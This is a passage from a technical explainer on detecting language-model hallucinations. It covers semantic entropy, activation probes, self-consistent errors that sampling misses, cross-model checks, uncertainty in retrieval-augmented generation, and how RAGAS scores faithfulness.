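| Embedding regression | A classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy and naive entropy use the same samples, so the gap of about 0.10 between their scores comes from grouping the samples by meaning. Semantic entropy's score was also stable, between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

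Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect *confabulations*, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data were wrong, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model misleads in pursuit of a reward. Their test counted every wrong answer, including these kinds, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. They also infer that confabulations were a main source of error, because embedding regression can detect other kinds of error but still did worse than semantic entropy. This inference is about open models from 2023 and may not hold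 for current ones.

The researchers withheld the source passages that come with some of these datasets because the models made too few errors when given them. Their results therefore cover answers from memory and don't show how well semantic entropy works in RAG. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding a passage to each TriviaQA question raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. A warning threshold set without passages would therefore flag far fewer answers in a RAG system.

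### Errors in the grouping

The score depends on grouping answers correctly by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand and found that their entailment model, a version of DeBERTa, correctly judged whether answers had the same meaning in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. For the sentence-length answers in the *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues instead prompted GPT-3.5 to compare two answers, because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

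Requiring two-way implication causes some mistakes. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. Both are right, but the rule put them in separate groups, and the method classified them as a confabulation. Whether a full date and a year should count as different answers depends on the question.

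Entailment models are also more available in some languages than in others. The multilingual study *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* instead turns each answer into a vector and groups answers whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.75, a threshold based on checks by native speakers. This method is simpler, but like BERTScore, it can miss a changed date.

### Long text

The basic method doesn't work well on a paragraph. Two biographies of the same person may agree on every fact they share and still differ in meaning, because one describes the person's family and the other their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn the paragraph into short questions:

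1. A language model splits the text into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. The check groups these three answers together with the original claim and calculates the discrete entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

For "It opened in 1934", one question might be "When did Aldmoor Bridge open?" If the new answers are 1932, 1934 and 1932, then these and the original claim form two groups of two, and the entropy is 0.69. Another question might be "In which decade did it open?" If every answer is "the 1930s", the entropy is 0. The second question lowers the average entropy without testing the year, which is the doubtful detail. Farquhar and colleagues found that poorly targeted questions were the main source of error in this procedure.

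For short answers, they loosened the usual grouping rule so that two answers share a group if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. To handle refusals, they set the score to its maximum if more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

The test used GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them wrong. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either an adapted version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only after each method had discarded the 20% of claims it rated most doubtful. The sample is small and covers one model and one kind of text.

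*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that needs no questions. It draws 25 answers to the original prompt, and an entailment model decides whether each one implies the claim, contradicts it or is neutral. The score is the entropy over these three groups. If two of five samples imply the opening year and three contradict it, the score is 0.67. The score would be 0 if all five contradicted it, because they would all be in one group. An operator would therefore need to check which group the samples fall into as well as the score.

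### The cost of sampling

With ten samples, the model writes ten extra answers for each one the user sees. Grouping them by meaning takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison made in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues consider this a small amount of computation with DeBERTa, since one comparison is faster than generating a single token with a large model. With GPT-3.5 as the entailment model, each direction needs a separate call, for up to 90 calls in all. Kossen and colleagues estimate that the whole method takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating one answer.

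The long-text version needs 18 short answers for each claim. The GPT-4 biographies had about seven claims each, so checking one biography took about 130 short answers, plus the calls to write the questions. The GPT-5 answers on the GDPR that Das and colleagues studied had about 18 claims each, so checking one would take more than 320 short answers.

A small set of samples can miss rare answers, as with SelfCheckGPT, and the measured entropy is then too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed that the discrete version underestimates entropy with ten samples compared with a hundred. The measured value can keep rising well past ten samples. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), which samples formal specifications for 161 programming tasks, reports an average entropy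 of 1.436 bits with five samples, 2.839 with 30 and 3.168 with 50. A threshold chosen for one number of samples therefore can't be reused for another.

McCabe and colleagues correct the estimate with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species from the number seen only once. If *f*₁ groups contain a single answer, the *n* samples cover an estimated share 1 − *f*₁/*n* of the distribution. For the bridge's opening year, the estimated coverage is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, so dividing the three observed meanings by the coverage gives an estimated total of 3/0.8 = 3.75. The full method combines this figure with one based on the entailment scores. On biomedical questions with a Mistral model, it reduced the mean squared error of the entropy estimate from 2.04 to 0.73.

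A more accurate entropy estimate does not always make a better detector. Pan, Guo and colleagues developed another correction for meanings missing from the samples in *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026). With five samples, it raised the average AUROC from 0.671 to 0.694. With ten, the uncorrected entropy scored higher, at 0.705 against 0.694, although the corrected method still estimated the number of meanings more accurately.

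### The Bayesian estimator

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, get more information from each sample. Their estimator starts with a belief about how the model's probability is spread over *K* possible meanings and updates it with the observed counts *c*₁ to *c*_K:

belief = Dirichlet(α + *c*₁, …, α + *c*_K)

A Dirichlet distribution assigns a likelihood to every way of dividing the probability, and α sets the strength of the initial belief. The estimated entropy is the average over these divisions. If *K* is 3 and α is 1, five identical answers give an expected entropy of 0.63 instead of 0, because five samples can't rule out other meanings.

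The full estimator also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. If the model gives "1934" a probability of 0.7, the meaning "it opened in 1934" has a probability of at least 0.7. Even a single sample is informative, because an answer with a probability close to 1 leaves little probability for other meanings. The number of meanings is usually unknown, so the estimator learns a typical range from a small training set (200 prompts in the experiments).

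The estimator also calculates the uncertainty of its estimate, so the system can stop early on easy prompts and draw more samples for hard ones. On average across datasets, it reached the same AUROC as the earlier method with 41% fewer samples. The advantage is largest with very few samples. On TriviaQA with a small Llama 3.2 model, its AUROC was 0.768 with two samples, against 0.699 for the discrete version, and 0.792 with five samples, against 0.775. Unlike the discrete version, the method needs access to token probabilities.

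### Probes

Kossen and colleagues avoid repeated sampling when the system is in use. They train a *probe*, a linear classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether semantic entropy is high or low. The training labels come from ten sampled answers per question, so training doesn't require correct answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model and can make a prediction before the model has written anything. Its AUROC for predicting high entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the task.

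The highest of these values should be treated with caution because they came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to such questions have few possible meanings and therefore low entropy, so a probe could score well just by recognising the type of question.

On tasks outside their training data, these probes detected wrong answers with an AUROC 2 to 10 points higher than probes trained directly on correctness. On familiar tasks, the two kinds performed about equally. Neither matched semantic entropy calculated from ten samples, but the semantic entropy probe needs much less computation. It does require access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

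*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) applies such probes to RAG. An earlier detector, ReDeEP, estimates how much a model relies on the retrieved text and how much on knowledge from training. SEReDeEP replaces both measures with ones based on predicted semantic entropy, and Wang reports accuracy 3% to 10% higher than ReDeEP's.

### Partial agreement between answers

Semantic entropy doesn't account for how close the groups are in meaning. The answers "12 May 1934", "spring 1934" and "1934" form three groups, and so do "1934", "1871" and "2005". Both sets have an entropy of 1.10, although the answers in the first set are nearly the same. Longer answers make this worse because they differ in more details. If ten sampled answers all fall into separate groups, the discrete score is ln 10 = 2.30, however similar the answers are.

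Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, do away with the groups and compare every pair of answers. If *f*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) is the similarity of two answers and τ is a scaling constant, their score is

SNNE = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(*f*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)/τ)

The SNNE score falls as the answers become more alike, even if no two mean exactly the same. SNNE raised the average AUROC across five question-answering datasets from 0.79 to 0.83 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.84 with Phi-3-mini. The gain was only 0.01 with the older Llama-2-7B, which writes shorter answers. ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, was the best similarity measure for summaries. Overlap in wording can apparently be a better guide than strict sameness of meaning when answers are long and nearly all of them differ somewhere. SNNE does not consistently outperform other methods, and it ranked near the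 middle of the ten that McCabe and colleagues compared.

*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) still groups answers but arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so small groups can belong to larger ones. Answers that fit into a clear hierarchy get a lower uncertainty score than answers without one. For long text, the method links each claim to the sampled responses that imply it, and a claim with few or no links gets a higher uncertainty score. This doesn't require generating questions. Zhao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across 24 combinations of models and datasets, including long answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

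## Which errors do sampling checks miss?

Sampling checks miss wrong answers that a model repeats across samples. Agreement between samples is evidence of truth only if wrong answers tend to vary. Guessed birthdays usually vary, but a model that learned a misconception from many web pages may produce it every time.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model gives all its right answers consistently, and repeats a fraction *r* of its wrong answers just as consistently. The samples contain nothing that separates the repeated errors from the right answers, so a sampling check does no better than chance on them. Even if it catches every other error, its AUROC is at most

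(1 − *r*) × 1 + *r* × 0.5 = 1 − *r*/2

If the model repeats half of its errors, the limit is 0.75, and drawing more samples doesn't raise it.

### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common these errors are and how well detectors find them. For each question, they took the model's answer *r*ᵍ at temperature 0 and drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer is a self-consistent error if

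*r*₁ ≡ *r*₂ ≡ … ≡ *r*₁₅ ≡ *r*ᵍ

where ≡ is the two-way implication that semantic entropy uses for grouping. Every other wrong answer is an *inconsistent error*.

An error counts as inconsistent if even one of the 15 samples gives a different answer, but some errors labeled consistent still vary occasionally. A model that changes its answer 5% of the time has a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of giving 15 matching samples. Some of these errors might also vary more at temperature 1, which the main SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy experiments used.

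Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger, so sampling can detect a smaller share at best. These counts use a single cutoff, complete agreement. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that earlier work had not measured how the share of errors that pass a consistency check depends on the threshold.

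To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four models and both datasets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
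| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True), without other samples | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on activations, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe on activations, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, depending on the model and dataset, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A score below 0.5 means that right answers tended to have higher entropy, which is supposed to indicate an error, than wrong ones. This can happen because the only wrong answers in the test set are ones that barely vary, while some of the right answers vary more.

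Semantic entropy's performance collapsed on self-consistent errors almost by definition, since the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation. The results for token probabilities and probes are more informative, because these methods don't depend on repeated sampling yet also did worse. Self-consistent errors resemble right answers in the model's probabilities and, to a lesser extent, in its internal activations.

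### Changing the prompt

A sampling check repeats exactly the same prompt, so it can't detect an answer that would change if the user worded the question differently. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this kind of variation *prompt multiplicity*. They gave 16 models several versions of the same multiple-choice questions, with the options or worked examples in a different order, or with the text paraphrased. If *G*(*p*(*x*)) is the model's choice for question *x* under prompt version *p*, the consistency of the model on that question is the probability that two randomly chosen versions give the same choice:

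SC(*x*) = Pr[*G*(*p*ᵢ(*x*)) = *G*(*p*ⱼ(*x*))]

They counted an answer as consistent if SC was at least 0.8.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in consistency. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35%, and each model's accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between prompt versions. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer at least once on about 60% of the questions, compared with 31% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Most errors on Med-HALT changed with the prompt, while most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, did not.

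Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether detector scores follow correctness or consistency. For each model, they averaged the scores of right and wrong answers separately, then tested whether the two averages differed across the 16 models. They repeated this for consistent and inconsistent answers. Using four detectors and three datasets, they ran 12 tests of each kind. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 11 of the 12 consistency tests and 6 of the 12 correctness tests.

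They conclude that detectors detect consistency, not correctness. This is a little too strong, because an adapted version of SelfCheckGPT did separate right from wrong answers on two of the three datasets. On one of these, Wiki-FACTOR, the result was clearer for correctness (*p* = 0.001) than for consistency (*p* = 0.058), though the p-values don't show how large the differences were. But on TruthfulQA, none of the four detectors separated right from wrong answers significantly, as one would expect where models repeat misconceptions. The models tested are old, and the results don't cover free-form answers.

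Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar problem with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Students on a graduate course sampled 50 answers per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options. On 77% of the entries, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave consistent answers less often and was slightly more accurate.

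Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every ordering for only 56% of them. A check that varied the order would have exposed some of the errors that repeated sampling missed. A few questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would inflate the measured error rate.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares models on known medical mistakes. After adjustment for benchmark scores, models that applied medical concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to these mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict vulnerability on that concept. Sampling checks also use differences in consistency within a single model to predict errors, but they measure consistency across repeated answers rather than related prompts.

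### Reasoning models

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) studies the effect of reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It uses Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one wouldn't isolate the effect, because the two usually differ in training as well. Each model answered every problem eight times.

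Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* of the answers are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the *collision index* is

*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

If four answers are wrong and three of them are the same, *C* is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons.

| Benchmark | 8B model, off → on | 32B model, off → on |
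|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

One possible explanation is that the model solves the easier problems when it reasons, leaving only those with an especially tempting wrong answer. To rule this out, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

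Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. A sampling check would have fewer errors to find, but the remaining ones would be harder to detect because the wrong answers agree more often. This is an inference from the collision index, since Althoubi tested majority voting and confidence scores, not SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy.

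The study also found that, in the 8B model, a high probability for the answer was a sign that it was correct with reasoning off, but wrong with reasoning on. A detector that uses word probabilities and is tuned in one mode could therefore rank wrong answers above correct ones in the other.

Ding ran a small test on three of Anthropic's Claude models, which reason internally even when the prompt asks for a direct answer. On 88% of 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those questions. The equivalent error rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%. Ding sampled only ten answers per question and had no control over temperature, so the test is weak evidence about the difference between the two models. But it shows that models newer than those Tan and colleagues tested also repeat errors.

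### A second model as checker

If two models repeat different errors, one can help detect the other's. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Their *cross-model probe* uses this difference. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small classifier predicts from the second model's activations whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines this prediction, *s*_V, with that of a probe on the first model, *s*_M:

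score = (1 − λ)*s*_M + λ*s*_V

The researchers chose the weight λ using validation data. Adding the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes came from the other dataset, and from 0.81 to 0.86 when they came from the same one. Inconsistent errors also became slightly easier to detect.

A larger second model from a different family helped most. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3B Llama model and to 0.879 with a 70B one. With Qwen2.5-72B it reached 0.869, and the best λ was 1, so the first model's activations contributed nothing. The second model needs only the text of the answer, so using it alone could also work for checking a model whose activations are not accessible, though this would still require labelled answers for training.

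Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, developed a check that uses only text and needs no training. They compare the first model's answers with one another and with answers from other models. If *s* is the similarity of two answers, the scores are

own disagreement = 1 − average *s*(own, own)
total disagreement = 1 − average *s*(own, other)
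cross-model term = total disagreement − own disagreement

In the bridge example, the model always answers that Aldmoor Bridge carries two railway lines, so its own disagreement is 0. Suppose four other models answer two, one, three and none, and *s* is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. Only one of the four answers matches the model's, so the total disagreement is 0.75 and the claim now looks doubtful.

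The researchers kept the number of answers equal by drawing two from each of five models instead of ten from one. Total disagreement had a higher average AUROC than own disagreement on all ten of their main datasets. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many errors therefore remained hard to detect, especially Claude's.

The cross-model term was most useful when the first model's answers agreed with one another. Some earlier methods save computation by using a second model only when the first seems uncertain, so they miss the repeated errors that a second model is best able to expose. FINCH-ZK, the system in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025), also uses agreement across models instead of one model's uncertainty.

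### When two models share an error

The 9.6% figure may overstate how independent models are, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Qwen2.5-14B and probably answers many of the same questions correctly. Questions that both models get wrong are a harder test of independence.

Ding looked at such questions for GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 GPQA items. The expected rate in the table accounts for how often each model chooses each option when it is wrong.

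| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The first two results are statistically significant and the third is not. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 items. Errors from different companies' models are clearly not independent here, and the wrong answers they shared were mostly ones each model gave consistently. But the numbers are small, and models are more likely to share an error when there are only three wrong options than when they answer in free text.

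Two models are most likely to share an error when both learned it from the same source, as with misconceptions that are common on the web. They can also share one because the question is ambiguous or, in RAG, because both were given the same false passage. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that cross-model disagreement underestimates uncertainty when the models have similar training data or architectures. They recommend using models from different developers rather than slightly altered copies of one model. A shared answer may also be correct but counted as an error because the answer key is wrong.

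### Harmless variation

Sampling checks also make the opposite mistake of flagging correct answers that vary. Suppose Ruth Calder designed five bridges and the question asks for one of them. Five samples could give five different correct answers, and semantic entropy would be at its maximum. Requests for summaries or explanations have the same problem because they have many good answers.

Comparing several models can make this problem worse. Hamidieh and colleagues found that their cross-model term worked best where the models tended to get the same questions right, as in translation and questions about a supplied passage. It worked worst on XSum, a summarization dataset, where models can write many different valid summaries, so disagreement is weaker evidence of error than on questions with a single short answer.

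A right answer can also vary across samples because the model is nearly guessing. Ganesh and colleagues argue that such an answer deserves as much caution as a wrong one, since a small change to the prompt might have produced an error. On this view, a warning about an unstable right answer is useful, even though it counts as a false alarm in a benchmark that labels answers only as right or wrong.

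### Mathematical reasoning

In mathematics, two samples can reach the same result by different steps, or different results by nearly the same steps. *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025), also titled *SelfCheck-Eval*, tested SelfCheckGPT on 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. GPT-4o gave five answers to each problem, and the researchers labelled one of them by comparing it with a human solution. The table compares the results with those on the WikiBio biographies. The first four columns show AUC-PR and the last two show Pearson correlation, all multiplied by 100.

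| Method | Wrong, WikiBio | Wrong, AIME | Right, WikiBio | Right, AIME | Correlation, WikiBio | Correlation, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 86.3 | 27.0 | 13.7 | – | – |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 92.5 | 87.6 | 66.1 | 17.5 | 74.1 | 5.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.4 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 57.0 | 78.3 | 30.1 |

The entailment version was barely better than chance on AIME. It scored 87.6 for finding wrong answers, but chance would score almost as high because 861 of the 998 answers were wrong. The prompt version did much better, covering about two thirds of the distance from chance to a perfect score for finding wrong answers and half of it for finding right ones. These results were not far below its results on WikiBio.

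The prompt version's correlation fell much more sharply, from 78.3 to 30.1. Part of this fall is probably because 82% of the AIME answers have the same label, which leaves little variation for the scores to correlate with. The entailment version can do well on mathematics, as it did with Llama-3.1-8B in the OpenHalDet comparison.

### Retrieval

In RAG, the samples usually come from the same prompt, which contains the same retrieved passages. If the passage about Aldmoor Bridge misprints the length, a model that follows the passage will repeat the wrong figure in every sample. The samples agree because they share a source, so their agreement is not evidence that the source is right.

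*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a retriever that finds two documents about coffee in pregnancy, one describing coffee as safe and the other warning about drinking too much. A model that relies on the first gives a confident but incomplete answer. The benchmark turns such questions into multiple-choice ones and measures uncertainty by the number of options needed to include the right answer with a chosen probability. Retrieval that improved accuracy often reduced uncertainty too, but this relationship did not hold when the retrieved text was irrelevant.

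*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five axioms for how a model's uncertainty should change when it receives a passage. Each axiom compares the model's answer without the passage to its answer with it.

| Axiom | Answer after adding the passage | Relation to the passage | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Positively consistent | Same | Passage supports the answer | Fall |
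| 2. Negatively consistent | Same | Passage contradicts the answer | Rise |
| 3. Positively changed | Different | Passage contradicts the old answer and supports the new one | Fall |
| 4. Negatively changed | Different | Passage supports the old answer and contradicts the new one | Rise |
| 5. Neutrally consistent | Same | Passage is irrelevant | Stay about the same |

The axioms describe how a detector should respond when the passage is true and doesn't contradict itself, so they don't cover the misprint.

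The tests covered seven methods on Llama-2 and Mistral models with three question-answering datasets. The methods were semantic entropy, entropy over wordings, versions of both that give more weight to important words, and three measures of similarity between samples. All seven generally satisfied axioms 1 and 3, but none satisfied axioms 2 and 4. When Llama-2 kept a wrong answer after receiving a passage from a keyword retriever, average semantic entropy on the PopQA dataset fell from 4.16 to 3.55 instead of rising. When a passage led the model from a right answer to a wrong one, average entropy fell from 4.15 to 3.55.

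Having a passage in the prompt seems to lower uncertainty, whether or not the passage helps. With Mistral on PopQA, average semantic entropy was 5.66 without a passage, 3.73 with an irrelevant one and 3.26 with a relevant one. All methods passed axiom 5 with Mistral on PopQA, but not on the other two datasets. With Llama-2, only the two word-weighted methods partly passed.

The main test of axioms 2 and 4 counts every wrong answer as contradicted by the retrieved passage, even though the passage may not mention the subject at all. The methods also failed both axioms in another version of the test, which used an entailment model to compare the answer with the passage.

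They propose a correction that multiplies the uncertainty score *U* by a factor based on the passage:

*U*_corrected = (*k*₄ − α) × *U*
α = *k*₁*E*(*r*₁, *r*₂) + *k*₂*R*(*c*, *r*₁) + *k*₃*R*(*c*, *r*₂)

Here *r*₁ is the answer without the passage *c*, and *r*₂ is the answer with it. *E* measures whether the two answers mean the same thing, and *R* measures how well the passage supports an answer. The best version used MiniCheck, a model trained to check text against a source, for *R*. Its weights *k*₁ to *k*₄ were 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. When the answer stays the same, full support from the passage makes α 1 and shrinks the uncertainty to a fifth, while no support makes α 0.05 and increases the uncertainty by 15%.

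The correction puts nearly all its weight on whether the passage supports the final answer, so it mainly adds a faithfulness check to a sampling check. With Llama-2 and a retriever that matches by meaning, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 67.5 to 75.9 on NQ-open (real search queries), from 73.4 to 79.8 on TriviaQA and from 63.8 to 72.5 on PopQA. But it didn't fix the axiom violations. On NQ-open, only 33% of the relevant cases satisfied axiom 2 after the correction, slightly fewer than before, and 47% satisfied axiom 4. The correction makes detection worse when the passage is false, because a false passage that supports the answer also reduces the estimated uncertainty.

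Varying the retrieved passages is a more direct way to expose a misleading one. Ganesh and colleagues found that paraphrasing a question often changed which documents the retriever returned, especially for questions that received inconsistent answers. They treat this as a new source of instability in RAG, but a detector can also paraphrase the question to test whether an answer depends on one document.

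Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, do this for systems that search several times while they reason. Their method, R²C, starts from the system's most likely series of searches and reasoning steps, and creates variations in three ways:

- It paraphrases a search query at a random step.
- It tells the model at a random step that the documents found so far are unhelpful, and has it search again.
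- It asks the model to check its final answer.

The confidence score is the share of the resulting answers that match the original. R²C retrieved an average of 25 different documents per question, compared with 16 for other methods. Its average AUROC was about 82%, over 5% better than the best earlier methods, and it needed only about three extra answers to match their performance with ten. If one document has the wrong length for Aldmoor Bridge, a new search may find another with the right one, but the answers will still agree if every document in the collection repeats the misprint.

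## How does RAGAS compute a faithfulness score?

RAGAS scores an answer's faithfulness as the share of its claims that the retrieved passages support. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for developers of RAG systems, who usually have no human-written correct answers for comparison. The name stands for Retrieval Augmented Generation Assessment and also refers to the open-source Python library that implements the method.

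### The procedure

The check has three steps:

1. A language model receives the question and the answer, and writes one or more short statements for each sentence of the answer. "Statement" is the RAGAS term for a claim.
2. The model receives the retrieved passages and the list of claims. For each claim it writes a brief explanation and then a verdict: "yes" if the passages support the claim, "no" if they don't.
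3. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

If *S* is the set of claims and *V* is the set of claims with a "yes", the score is

*F* = |*V*| / |*S*|

The first prompt includes the question because a short answer may not be a complete claim. If the question is when Aldmoor Bridge opened and the answer is "1934", the claim to check is "Aldmoor Bridge opened in 1934". In the second step, a claim is supported if a reader could infer it from the passages, so a paraphrase counts as supported. The model writes its explanation before its verdict, which makes it compare the claim with the passages first.

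Es and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for both steps. The second prompt contains all the claims, so checking an answer takes two calls to the model, far fewer than SelfCheckGPT's prompt version needs.

RAGAS also calculates two other scores. For *answer relevance*, a model writes questions that the answer would fit, and RAGAS averages their similarity to the original question. *Context relevance* is the share of sentences in the retrieved passages that help to answer the question, so it measures the quality of the retrieval rather than the answer.

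### The bridge example

The invented answer about Aldmoor Bridge contains four claims. The table shows the verdicts if the verifier makes no mistakes.

| Claim | Explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Calder designed the bridge | The passage names Calder as the designer | Yes |
| It opened in 1934 | The passage gives 1932 | No |
| It is 410 metres long | The passage gives 410 metres | Yes |
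| It carries two railway lines | The passage does not mention railways | No |

The score is 2/4 = 0.5. The railway claim, which both sampling checks rated as safe, fails here.

### What the ratio hides

Every claim counts equally toward the score. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes twenty claims, and all are supported except one, which gives ten times the right dose. The answer scores 19/20 = 0.95. An answer with one supported claim and the same wrong dose scores 0.5, although it is just as dangerous to a patient who follows it. An error about the color of the packaging would lower either score as much as the wrong dose does.

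A model can also raise its score by adding supported claims. If the answer about the bridge included six more facts copied from a longer passage, it would score 8/10 = 0.8 with the same two errors. A wordy system can therefore outscore a brief one even if both make the same number of errors per answer.

The ratio doesn't distinguish contradicted claims from unmentioned ones either. The opening year and the railway lines each cost the answer 0.25.

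Averaging over many answers also hides how the errors are distributed. An average of 0.95 can mean that every answer has one unsupported claim in twenty, or that one answer in twenty is entirely invented and the rest are fully supported. The result also depends on whether the operator averages the answers' scores or pools their claims. The two answers about the medicine average (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, but 20 of their 22 claims are supported, so the pooled score is 0.91. In the legal test by Das and colleagues, the pooled score of GPT-5 with a keyword retriever on the GDPR would be 0.985, although a fifth of its answers contained an error.

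One response is to change how the verdicts combine. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) replaces yes and no with five levels of support, and the ordinary average with a power mean:

*M*ₚ = [(1/*n*) Σᵢ *v*ᵢᵖ]^(1/*p*)

Here *vᵢ* is the verdict on claim *i*. If *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, the lowest verdicts count for more. If each supported claim about the medicine has a value of 1 and the wrong dose has a value of 0.1, the twenty-claim answer scores 0.96 with *p* = 1 and 0.69 with *p* = −1, while the two-claim answer scores 0.55 and 0.18. A strict average therefore lowers the score more for a single bad claim, but it still doesn't distinguish a wrong dose from a wrong color. The paper's results on faithfulness were best with a lenient setting, where they were about as good as those of RAGAS. The five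 levels helped mainly with relevance, where an answer can be partly on topic.

Unlike the ratio, the list of verdicts from the second step shows which claims failed and why, so a developer who keeps the list can avoid most of these problems.

### The WikiEval test

Es and colleagues knew of no public dataset for testing their scores against human judgment, so they built one, WikiEval. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after the training cutoff of the model they used. For each page, ChatGPT wrote a question that the introduction could answer, then answered it twice, once with the introduction in the prompt and once without.

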